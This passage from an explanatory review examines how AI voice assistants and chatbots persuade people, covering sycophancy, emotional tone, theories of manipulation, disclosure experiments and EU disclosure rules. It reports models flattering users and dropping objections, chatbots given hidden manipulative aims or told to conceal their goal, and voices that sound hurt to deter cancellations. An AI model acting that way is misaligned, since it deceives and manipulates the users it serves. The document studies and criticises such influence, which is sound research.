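Most of the conversations contained what the researchers call sycophancy. The model praised users' insights, softened its objections or dropped a point when the user resisted. Participants in these conversations rated the AI's arguments as closer to their own beliefs (by 2.65 points on an 11-point scale), reported more positive feelings (1.90 points) and found the conversation more persuasive (1.70 points). Sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed.

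This finding resembles the difference between liking a voice and following its advice, but the evidence for it is limited. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, which left few for comparison. The estimated association between sycophancy and opinion was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to +0.44. That range includes effects as large as the one the model had when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

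The analysis may also have masked an effect of flattery. If it used the same opinion scale as the main results, flattery that helped the model argue both positions would have lowered scores in one group and raised them in the other, partly cancelling out. The researchers also did not assign flattery at random. They measured it from the words in the transcripts, so the result is not direct evidence about a flattering tone of voice.

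Comparing the two positions gives firmer evidence that people are poor judges of how persuasive a conversation is. Participants rated the conversations about equally persuasive whichever position the model took, but one position moved opinions more than twice as far as the other.

All these results come from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. About 29% of those who started the study dropped out or were excluded, mostly because of technical problems.

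A smaller experiment suggests that newer models can also persuade people in speech. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against participants' views on questions such as whether social media make people stupid. The 24 people in the audio group changed their minds more than a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (*p* = 0.002). Judging by the group sizes, the control group had only nine people. The audio group also saw a transcript on the screen. Again, the researchers did not vary the emotional tone.

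### The same case in different voices

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a team at Brigham Young University had AI agents phone 4,300 people and try to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

Female-sounding and male-sounding agents were equally persuasive overall. However, taking positions that went against gender stereotypes made the female-sounding agents less persuasive, but not the male-sounding ones.

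The researchers did not vary emotional tone, but it could work in a similar way. An urgent voice might help an argument about flooding and hurt one about pensions, and an average over both topics would then show no effect. The agents' wording could also vary, as in any live conversation, partly because people may talk differently to a man's voice than to a woman's.

In *Gendered Science Communication*, Liu played 645 Americans the same message about climate change, spoken by men and women whose voices differed in pitch. All the speakers changed listeners' beliefs by similar amounts. The experiment did not vary emotional tone.

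Dubiel and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, described in the previous section, comes closer to testing delivery. A hidden operator chose the assistant's replies, so both groups heard the same kinds of argument, such as a newspaper report that an airline's staff might go on strike. Participants found the debating voice more truthful than the audiobook voice, but they found its message no more convincing.

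Each group followed the assistant's advice in 21 of 52 bookings, or 40%. With only 13 people per group, this is weak evidence that delivery makes no difference. Even if each person's four decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups would run from about −19 to +19 percentage points.

The two voices in the booking experiment also differed in speed and pitch variation, because the researchers had matched voices in pairs on these measures but took these two from different pairs. The debating voice spoke about 200 words per minute, against 244 for the audiobook voice, and its pitch varied far less (a standard deviation of 30 Hz against 169). Participants also found it quieter, and it had been built from poorer material. Perhaps it seemed more truthful because its slower speech gave people more time to think.

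The experiment compared two speaking styles, two speakers and two levels of audio quality, rather than two emotions. It also measured which flight listeners chose, and most people are less attached to an airline than to a political view.

### Separating the tone from the argument

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary political speech whether a speaker's tone changes listeners' opinions, because speakers change their tone with their topic. Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024), in *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*, found this pattern in recordings from the 2012 US presidential campaign. Barack Obama varied his pitch and volume more when he talked about religion and the economy, while Mitt Romney spoke more monotonously about technology, education and defence. If listeners respond well to Obama on the economy, they may be responding to his policy or to his voice.

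Damann and colleagues propose two ways to address this problem. The first is to compare instances of a candidate repeating a catchphrase almost word for word, sometimes with energy and sometimes flatly. The second is an experiment, for which they made nearly 1,000 recordings using voice actors and audio-editing software. Software can change pitch or volume alone, but the result may not resemble how people vary their speech. Actors sound natural but change many features at once. The researchers focused on how listeners judge a candidate, for example as competent or trustworthy, rather than whether listeners adopt the candidate's policies.

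The same approach would work for synthetic voices and opinions:

1. Write strong and weak arguments for and against several policies, and fix the wording.
2. Generate each argument in several synthetic voices, each with a neutral, a warm and an urgent tone, and check the recordings for emotion and intelligibility.
3. Assign each participant at random to one argument in one tone. Have one further group read the arguments and another hear something unrelated.
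4. Measure opinions before the recording, straight after it and a month later. Then offer a real action, such as signing a petition or donating part of the payment for taking part.

The effect of tone can be compared with the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments spoken in the same tone. If a warm voice shifts opinions by 1 point and a better argument shifts them by 8, tone matters little. Comparing listeners with the group that reads the arguments would show whether speech adds anything to the words. The petition would show whether people who changed their minds were also willing to act.

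Conversations are harder to control, but Frantzi and colleagues' system offers a practical starting point. A language model wrote each reply, and a separate text-to-speech model spoke it. An experimenter could instruct the speech model to sound neutral instead of cheerful without changing the language model's instructions. Users might still respond differently to the two voices, which would change the later replies. The experimenter could measure these changes by comparing the transcripts, for instance by counting the factual claims in each.

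Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a change of tone moves opinions by 0.2 points on Frantzi's scale, about a fifth of the largest effect the arguments produced. Changes in individual opinions in that study had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, so an experimenter would need about 900 people per tone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two tones would take about 1,800 people, nearly three times as many as Frantzi and colleagues had across their four groups.

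## When influence by tone counts as manipulation

An experiment can show that customers buy more kettles when they hear an excited voice, but not whether the shop wronged them. Much influence is harmless or even welcome, whereas manipulation is wrongful because of how it shapes a person's decision. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. Tone of voice is a hard case because it makes no explicit claim and leaves the listener with all her options.

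### Persuasion, nudging and deception

Philosophers often reserve "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can assess for themselves. In this sense, an assistant persuades a customer if it truthfully tells her that the blue kettle uses less electricity. Nudging changes how options appear without removing any of them or significantly changing their cost, as when the assistant reads out the blue kettle first. Deception gives her a false belief, for example that only two kettles are left. Impersonation is deception about who is speaking, such as when a shop clones her sister's voice to recommend the kettle.

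Manipulation overlaps with other wrongs, such as impersonation and deception. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a swindler who claims to be a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller. He asks a woman to withdraw her life savings, then disappears with them. He manipulates her by deceiving her. A commanding tone might make the fraud more convincing, but the fraud would be wrong whatever tone he used.

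Manipulation is harder to judge when no one lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation. If so, almost any expressive voice would be manipulative, since tone is neither a threat nor an argument. The main accounts of manipulation are narrower, but they exclude different cases.

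### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) explains that, on their view, the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to understand the decision. An attempt that the target sees through does not count as manipulation. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open. An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. For example, a smoker can tell roughly why a cigarette packet has a frightening picture on it, so the picture's influence is not hidden.

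Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", he points out, the definition would be far too broad and might cover a good friend who describes an option attractively and "with a cheerful voice". His account makes manipulation a matter of degree and leaves some cases borderline. More recently, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he has described manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating, which would exclude the cheerful friend more clearly.

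Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts the levers of belief, desire and emotion in another person's mind. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, and desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters most in it. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Noggle lists "certain tones of voice" among the ways to do this without asserting anything.

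According to the abstract of *Manipulative Actions*, influence is manipulative if the resulting state is less than ideal "as the manipulator sees it". A salesman who tries to thrill customers about a kettle is therefore manipulating them if he thinks it is nothing special and fakes his excitement, but not if he is sincerely thrilled by it.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether his method shows them a reason for it. He may choose the method only because it works, without wanting to mislead anyone. Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is happening. Hidden influence can also be innocent, as when a patient doesn't notice a nurse assisting at an operation.

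### The argument against persuasive tone

A critic of expressive sales voices can build an argument from these accounts:

1. A change of tone changes some people's choices while the words stay the same.
2. The tone gives them no reason for the choice.
3. Listeners do not notice the influence or cannot discount it.
4. The company selects the tone for this effect, and not for the listeners' benefit.

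If all four premises are true, the company is steering its customers for its own ends in a way they cannot properly assess. However, the accounts do not all depend on the same premises. If listeners could easily notice the influence, Susser and his co-authors would no longer call it manipulation, but Klenk still might, because he cares more about how the company chose its method.

The clearest estimate of how much tone changes choices, about 5 percentage points, comes from human speakers. At that rate, a shop with a million customers would change 50,000 decisions, even if so weak an influence hardly takes the decision away from any one customer. The shop can also run larger experiments than most researchers can. Noggle counts failed attempts as manipulative too, so on his account a shop that tries a pleading voice without success has still done something wrong.

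### Can a tone give a reason?

The obvious objection to the second premise is that tone can carry information. A doctor's hesitation may reveal that she is unsure of a diagnosis, and an urgent shout signals that there is little time. Someone who listened only to the words would make worse decisions.

Tone is evidence only if it varies with the facts. Suppose half of a shop's kettles are good, and its assistant sounds excited about 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A customer who hears excitement should be 80% confident that the kettle is good, up from 50%. If the assistant sounds excited about every kettle, or about those with the highest profit margin regardless of quality, her confidence should stay at 50%.

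The second premise is therefore true of some voices and false of others. A developer could make a voice hesitate when the system has little information about a product, which would help customers. A fixed instruction to sound "cheerful and friendly" produces the same delivery whatever the product is like. This can be worse than giving the listener no reason to choose the product, because she may think she has one. Like Van Zant and Berger's listeners, she may infer that the speaker likes the product, even if a developer set the tone before the shop stocked it.

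Expressive speech can also help people use the reasons they already have. If a lively voice makes a comparison of two kettles easier to follow, it helps the customer deliberate, even though the liveliness is not itself a reason to buy either one. Applying Sunstein's test therefore requires knowing whether the voice helped the listener deliberate or influenced the choice in some other way.

### Do listeners notice?

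Dubiel and colleagues asked participants in their meal experiment to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of seven factors had influenced their choices. The factors included the ingredients, health, novelty and the way the assistant presented the meals. Among the 73 people who had heard both the older and the more lifelike voices, presentation had the lowest mean rank, 3.10, compared with an average of 4 across all seven factors. It ranked significantly below the ingredients, familiarity with the cuisine and good experiences with similar dishes, but its differences from the other three factors could easily be due to chance.

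The researchers call their findings on awareness "mixed". Participants who heard both kinds of voice gave presentation more weight than those who heard only the older one, so some of them probably noticed the difference. The question asked about "the way the assistant presented the menu options", which people could have taken to include more than the voice.

Participants who gave presentation a low rating were not necessarily mistaken. The voice probably changed only a minority of choices, so most participants may have been right that the ingredients mattered more. A better test of awareness is whether the people who followed the lifelike voice most often also gave presentation the most weight. The correlation was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.42, so the participants whom the voice swayed may have been somewhat aware of its influence or not aware at all.

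When Zhang and colleagues asked their 36 participants to identify the tones at the end of the study, they were right 76.1% of the time. The emotional tone was the easiest to identify (83.3%), and the authoritative tone, which had the largest effect on product choices, was the hardest (66.7%). The researchers conclude that the voices manipulated people who could generally tell them apart. They do not report the direct test, which is whether participants who recognised a tone were any less affected by it.

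Participants showed no suspicion during the tasks. A few noticed that the voice changed, but thought this was normal for voice shopping or news reporting. Yet in the interviews afterwards, between 14 and 22 of the 36, depending on the task, stressed the importance of the voice, and six said that it often outweighed the content. This makes it harder to describe the influence as hidden. But the participants were reviewing recordings of their sessions and answering questions about the voices, so they may have realised only then that tone had mattered.

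A customer can recognise excitement in a voice just by listening, but to notice its influence on her, she has to know what she would have done if the voice had been neutral, and she never heard the neutral version. Suppose 46 out of 100 customers buy a kettle after hearing an excited voice, compared with 40 out of 100 after a neutral one. The tone accounts for roughly six of the 46 sales, but none of the 46 buyers can tell whether it changed her decision.

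Even a customer who suspects the voice is influencing her may not be able to correct for it. She may discount its excitement too little and still lean towards the kettle, or discount it so much that she rejects a good kettle because the voice sounded keen. Some of Zhang's participants seem to have become wary. Seven said the tone in one of the question-answering tasks resembled a sales pitch or a short online video.

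Knowing that a shop wants to sell something does not tell a customer how much the tone of its sales voice is affecting her. In Van Zant and Berger's study, for instance, a warning about a paid review did not detectably weaken the effect of the voice. A defender of sales voices can point out that adults know what shops want, and Sunstein similarly notes about advertising that everybody knows a car company wants to sell cars. The third premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about discounting than about noticing.

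### Why the company chose the tone

Companies usually have mixed motives. A shop may choose a cheerful voice partly because customers enjoy it. Sunstein observes that putting people in a good mood, for example by taking them to lunch, is not manipulation if no one is trying to influence their choices. One way to separate the motives is to ask what evidence would make the company change the voice. A company that would drop the voice as soon as customers found it tiresome is at least partly serving them, while one that would keep a voice that increased both sales and regretted purchases is serving itself.

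Human sellers also sound cheerful to help them sell, and most people do not call that manipulation, though this may show only that people are too lenient with some sellers. Unlike a synthetic voice, a human seller cannot test a thousand deliveries and use the most profitable one on every customer, and her real opinion often affects how she sounds. People also expect someone behind a counter to be keen on the goods, but they may think of the assistant in their kitchen as an adviser. Sunstein argues that the expectations attached to a role affect how we should judge an influence, so the same enthusiastic tone could be acceptable from a shop's own assistant but objectionable from one that seems independent.

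It may also be unclear who selected the tone. If software tests many deliveries and keeps whichever sells most, perhaps nobody at the company knows why that delivery works. Sunstein thinks manipulation requires an intentional manipulator. People did choose to make sales the goal and to measure nothing else, so this requirement may not excuse the company. Klenk's account applies easily because it requires only indifference to whether the method shows customers a reason to buy.

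Outsiders may need to look at the company's aims because the conversation itself reveals so little. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people who discussed everyday problems with a text chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent, or beneficial. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion did not track how much people's beliefs changed. An auditor who reads a voice assistant's transcripts has even less evidence, because transcripts leave out the tone. The company's records of which voices it tested and what it measured would be more informative.

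### Steering people for their own good

A company could also use tone to help people. Dubiel and colleagues mention studies of assistants that encourage users to ask questions during a search, save energy or behave more sustainably, and report that some people would welcome help with bad habits. None of these studies examined the assistant's voice as a means of influence. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that an engaging voice could help in therapy or mindfulness exercises, if users consent.

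An emotionally expressive voice can be manipulative even when it is meant to help. Sunstein argues that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that she ends up enjoying. He accepts that manipulation can benefit people, such as a smoker who desperately wants to quit. But he thinks that people usually know their own interests best, and he asks why someone who wants to help them would not simply give them information and reasons. Shen and colleagues point out that talking a person out of a considered choice can be good for society and still be paternalistic towards her. An assistant that sounds disappointed whenever a user turns up the heating might reduce emissions, but it would also pressure someone who is keeping a sick parent warm.

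Consent matters more than good intentions. In Sunstein's view, a person's consent can justify manipulation, but disclosure alone cannot. A runner chooses the influence herself if she asks her voice assistant to sound stern when she skips training, but not if the company adds the stern voice without asking and mentions it in the terms of service.

### Five test cases

The table applies the four accounts to five voices.

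| Voice | Hidden influence | Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful shop assistant | No | No | No, if the cheer suits the occasion | Only if the aim is to sell |
| A calm emergency voice | No | No | No, unless it hides the danger | No |
| A voice tuned by sales experiments | Usually | Depends on why it sells | Unclear | Yes |
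| A voice the user selected | No, until the company uses it to sell | Usually not | No, if she simply enjoys it | No, until the company uses it to sell |
| A machine that sounds hurt when a user cancels | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cheerful shop assistant is a problem for Klenk's account of manipulation. If she is cheerful out of politeness, she is not trying to make anyone buy. But if her employer has told her to smile because smiling increases sales, neither of them may care whether a smile gives customers a reason to buy. On that account, much of ordinary retail then seems wrongfully manipulative. Someone who finds that absurd can say that this kind of manipulation is too mild to matter, or that carelessness is not enough to make an influence manipulative.

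A calm emergency voice works on people's feelings and gives no argument for walking to the exit, but it can improve their deliberation because panic makes it harder to think. Noggle's standard for emotions is more demanding, since some fear is appropriate in a fire. A voice meets this standard if it keeps people calm enough to notice the exit, but not if it relaxes them so much that they delay leaving. Even if the voice did bypass deliberation, it might be acceptable, because saving lives is a better justification than selling a product. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified.

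The accounts differ most on the voice tuned by sales experiments. For Klenk, the voice is manipulative if the company selected it by measuring only sales. Sunstein would need to know why that voice sold the most, since it might have been the clearest and so helped customers understand the product better. Noggle's account is hard to apply because it depends on the manipulator's own view of what customers ought to feel, and perhaps nobody at the company has one. This is a weakness in the account, since a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by never thinking about the matter.

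A user who selects a warm voice has not necessarily agreed to let the company use it to sell her things. Dubiel and colleagues recommend letting users adjust an assistant's voice to protect them from unwanted influence, but also suggest that people who like a voice may follow it with less reflection. If so, users could unknowingly choose the voice that influences them most. The evidence that liking a voice leads to compliance is inconsistent, but a company could avoid the risk by using a neutral voice for recommendations that earn it money and the user's chosen voice for everything else.

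A machine that sounds hurt works like the sulking in Noggle's example. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to make her give his preference more weight than they both know it deserves. He hides nothing from her, since she already knows what he wants. A subscription service that responds to "cancel" in a hurt voice does the same by drawing the user's attention to the machine's apparent feelings when she should be deciding whether the service is worth the money.

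Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can reply in two ways. They can say that the user hears the pressure and can resist it, so the voice is objectionable for some other reason. Or they can say that the company's reason for choosing the tone, which is to reduce cancellations, is hidden. The first reply excludes a case that most people would call manipulative. The second is more convincing, but many users will guess the reason, and it seems odd that the design should stop being manipulative when they do.

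### Expressing an emotion that a system may lack

The hurt voice may also be deceptive, because the system may feel nothing when a user leaves. But expressing an emotion one does not have is not always deceptive. An audiobook narrator can sob through a death scene without misleading anyone, because listeners know she is performing. Similarly, someone who treats a synthetic voice's cheerfulness as a style forms no false belief about what the machine feels.

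An emotionally expressive voice becomes deceptive when a company uses it to make people believe in feelings that the company has no reason to think exist. Dubiel and colleagues cite work by Elizabeth Dula and others on "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a design uses a machine's human-like qualities, including its voice, to influence people. They also cite an argument that cuteness in home robots can be a dark pattern (a design that steers users towards what serves the company) when it draws out an emotional response so that the company can collect data about the user's emotions.

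By Noggle's definition of lying, a company can lie about its AI system's feelings even if nobody has settled whether such systems have any. He defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. A company that has no idea whether its system can suffer does not believe that it suffers. If the company scripts the assistant to tell users that leaving hurts, and wants them to believe it, the script is a lie by this definition. A hurt tone alone asserts nothing, but it can create the same impression indirectly. Even if the system did have something like feelings, a wounded tone that a marketing team had chosen in advance would not be evidence of them.

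An assistant's excited sales voice is more likely to mislead customers about the product than about the assistant's feelings. Few customers will believe that the assistant cares whether they buy a kettle, but they may well believe that someone who knows about kettles thinks highly of this one. If nobody does, the tone has misled them, even if every word was true.

An experiment could test whether a hurt-sounding voice must deceive people to dissuade them from cancelling a subscription. Everyone who tried to cancel would hear the same hurt reply, but half would first learn that the company had chosen the tone to keep subscribers and had no evidence that the system feels anything. If the reply did not dissuade the informed group, its effect probably depended on a false belief. If it dissuaded both groups equally, people were responding to the sound of distress whatever they believed about its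 source. The tone could still be manipulative in that case, but correcting the belief would not protect listeners from it.

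## Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic

Some manipulation depends on a false belief, which a company could correct by telling listeners the truth about the voice. This is disclosure, and it can cover several different facts. A shop could tell customers four things about the assistant that recommends the blue kettle:

- The voice is synthetic ("You are speaking to an automated assistant").
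- The shop chose its tone to persuade ("We use an excited voice because it sells more kettles").
- It serves someone's interest ("The manufacturer pays us for each kettle we sell").
- It adapts to the listener's mood ("This assistant speaks differently when you sound tired").

A customer who has used voice assistants for years hardly needs to be told that a voice is synthetic, but she may not know that it is listening for signs of tiredness or why it sounds excited. Most laws and experiments on disclosure deal only with telling listeners that the voice is synthetic.

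### Loan-renewal calls

The largest reported effect of disclosure on purchases comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*. They worked with a financial company in China that offered customers loan renewals by phone, and randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a human worker or a voice chatbot. The calls followed a tightly structured format. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a news release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot, while others learned it at the start of the conversation, after the conversation, or only after buying.

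When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers this before the conversation cut purchases by 79.7%. The chatbot then made about 20 sales for every 25 that an inexperienced worker would have made from the same number of calls.

Luo and colleagues suggest that customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot bought less because they thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. These customers were curt with it, and their calls were much shorter. The same chatbot sold well when customers did not know what it was, so the researchers attribute the drop in sales to prejudice against machines. They found that unanswered calls and hang-ups could not explain the drop.

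This explanation is less certain than the fall itself. Customers may also have taken an automated call as a sign of mass marketing, regardless of how knowledgeable they thought the chatbot was. The effect could well be smaller today, because customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019.

Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing the chatbot later reduced the loss of sales, which they present as good news for companies. Later disclosure serves customers less well, because someone who learns about the chatbot after buying cannot use that information in her decision. Even a notice just before the purchase comes after she has formed an impression of the caller.

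### A game with cloned voices

Schanke and colleagues found no sign of such a penalty when they measured trust with a one-round version of the investment game. Each of their 1,118 players, all from the United States or Canada, chose "in" or "out". If a player chose "in", the partner could take some money and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die that gave both of them a five-in-six chance of a payoff. The partner was actually a program that always rolled the die.

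Before deciding, about half the players received a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. The researchers reused messages that people had written in earlier experiments. Players either read the message or heard it in a default male voice or a clone of their own voice, which software had just made from a consent statement they read over the phone. Some players also learned that their partner was an AI. This made seven conditions:

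| Message from the partner | Players without disclosure | Players with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 236 |
| Text | 109 | No such group |
| Default male voice | 108 | 107 |
| Clone of the player's voice | 112 | 115 |

About 75% of players chose "in", both with and without disclosure. Given the number of players, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −5 to +5 percentage points. This is good evidence against a large drop like the one in the loan calls, but disclosure could still have changed trust by a few points.

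Players who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that their partner was an AI were the most trusting, with 89.5% choosing "in". The published regression coefficients and the overall average imply that about 86% of all players who heard a clone chose "in", compared with about 83% for text, 79% for the default voice and 68% for no message. The clone did not differ significantly from a written message without disclosure, so a company that switched from text to a cloned voice might gain nothing.

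The default voice was also male for everyone, so for women the clone changed the speaker's apparent sex as well as its similarity to them. A follow-up experiment with 666 people, who all knew their partner was an AI, added a group that heard a randomly chosen voice. The closer a voice was to the player's own in pitch and voice quality, the more likely the player was to choose "in". This supports the explanation that people trust a voice like their own, although similarity is different from emotional tone.

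The later journal version, *Digital Lyrebirds*, also reports no evidence that disclosure weakens the effect of a cloned voice, and adds that the effect grows as the audio becomes clearer. The clones in the original experiment were rough because the software had only a phone recording to copy, so listeners might trust a modern clone more than they trusted these.

The roughness may also explain why disclosure made so little difference, since Schanke and colleagues suggest that their players could already tell that the voices were artificial. Luo's chatbot sold as well as a proficient human, so the disclosure probably surprised many customers. In Schanke's experiment, disclosure would probably have most surprised players who read a message written by a person, but there was no such group. The situations also differed, because a customer who dislikes talking to a machine can end an unwanted sales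 call, whereas the players had signed up for a game and had to choose either way. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that people now struggle to tell synthetic speech from real recordings, so a company cannot assume that listeners will guess that a voice is synthetic.

### Labels on messages and chatbots

Recent experiments on AI labels have mostly used written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote every argument, but the researchers either attributed it to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no source.

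The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling an argument as AI-written changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). The label did change what many participants believed about authorship, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument. Older participants responded less to an argument labeled as AI-written than to one labeled as human-written, but the effects of the two labels did not differ significantly overall.

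Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a disclosure of persuasive intent in live written conversations. They had 1,500 British adults chat with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

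| What participants saw | Average change in support (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Disclosing the instructions cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. Participants in that group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. After the two required rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

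Everyone in the experiment also knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. This knowledge therefore protected people less than seeing the chatbot's instructions did. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a similar result for financial choices. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

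Perhaps people expect a bank to have a stake in what they buy, but not to recommend a plainly worse fund. Seeing the exact instructions makes it clearer how the advice might be wrong. But the instructions in the British experiment also revealed an attempt to hide something, which would annoy many people. A shop that disclosed only that it had chosen an excited voice to increase sales might get a milder reaction, and the effect of the notice might fade as customers got used to it.

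Labels affect people's ratings more than they affect persuasion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the label named an AI as the artist. A label can therefore make people like a message less without making it less persuasive, just as listeners can like a voice without following its advice. A survey that finds lower trust in labelled AI speech would not show that the label protects listeners' choices from the voice's influence.

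These results may not apply to emotional tone. The written arguments relied on facts and evidence, which are as useful from a machine as from a person. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on such arguments, and they expect labels to reduce persuasion more when an appeal sounds more human. An excited voice is such an appeal, so disclosure could weaken it more than it weakens a list of facts.

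### Fewer sales, but the same effect of tone

Even a large fall in sales would not prove that disclosure protects people from the influence of tone. Suppose a shop calls 4,000 customers and assigns 1,000 to each combination of voice and notice, with these invented results:

| | Neutral voice | Excited voice | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a notice | 10% buy | 14% buy | 4 points | 1.4 |
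| With a notice that the voice is synthetic | 5% buy | 7% buy | 2 points | 1.4 |

The notice halves sales with both voices, but the excited voice still sells 40% more than the neutral one. This could happen if half the customers hung up as soon as they heard the notice. Of the 500 who stayed on the line in each group, 50 would buy after hearing the neutral voice and 70 after hearing the excited one. These are the same rates as without the notice, 10% and 14%, so the notice would not have helped these listeners resist the tone. The shop would also have as much reason as before to use the excited voice.

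If disclosure removed the effect of tone, sales would be equal for the two voices after the notice. Instead, the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2, which could suggest that the notice halved the effect of tone, while the ratio suggests no change. Both calculations are correct, but the ratio better indicates whether the people who stayed were still as easy to influence. The best solution is to record who hangs up and report purchases both for everyone called and for those who listened.

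Testing this takes a large experiment. If the notice removed the effect of tone and 5% of customers then bought after hearing either voice, researchers would need about 3,700 customers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the ratio. That is nearly 15,000 people, more than twice as many as Luo and colleagues had.

The field experiment in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) comes closest to this design. A voice chatbot from YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, called 11,000 randomly assigned drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by around 11%, far less than the fall in loan renewals. The two outcomes are not directly comparable, and the drivers also had a good reason to listen, because the calls offered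 them work.

The researchers also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words, the equivalents of "oh" and "um". This raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and the probability that drivers intended to accept an order by 10.1%. The outcomes still improved when the chatbot also disclosed that it was a chatbot. Xu and colleagues conclude that sounding more human may counteract the negative effect of disclosure.

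This finding should concern regulators, because a company could comply with a disclosure rule and then use hesitations and interjections to win back the customers it lost. However, fillers change the words as well as the delivery, and "um" expresses no particular emotion, so the experiment does not show whether an excited or warm tone would still influence listeners after disclosure.

Two experiments described earlier also help answer the question. Fan and Liu varied the tone and what listeners believed about the speaker, but their sample was too small to show whether one altered the effect of the other. Van Zant and Berger's warning about a paid review produced a pattern much like the one in the invented numbers, but they used human speakers and measured ratings instead of purchases. An experiment that combined a synthetic voice, different emotional tones, a disclosure and real purchases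 would answer much more of the question.

### Disclosure duties in December 2026

The most extensive disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must do so no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that preserved sales in the loan calls. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 does not prescribe a specific interface, so a provider could use a spoken sentence or a message on a screen.

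Article 50(2) adds a duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), gave existing systems more time to comply. Systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The duty now applies to both. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

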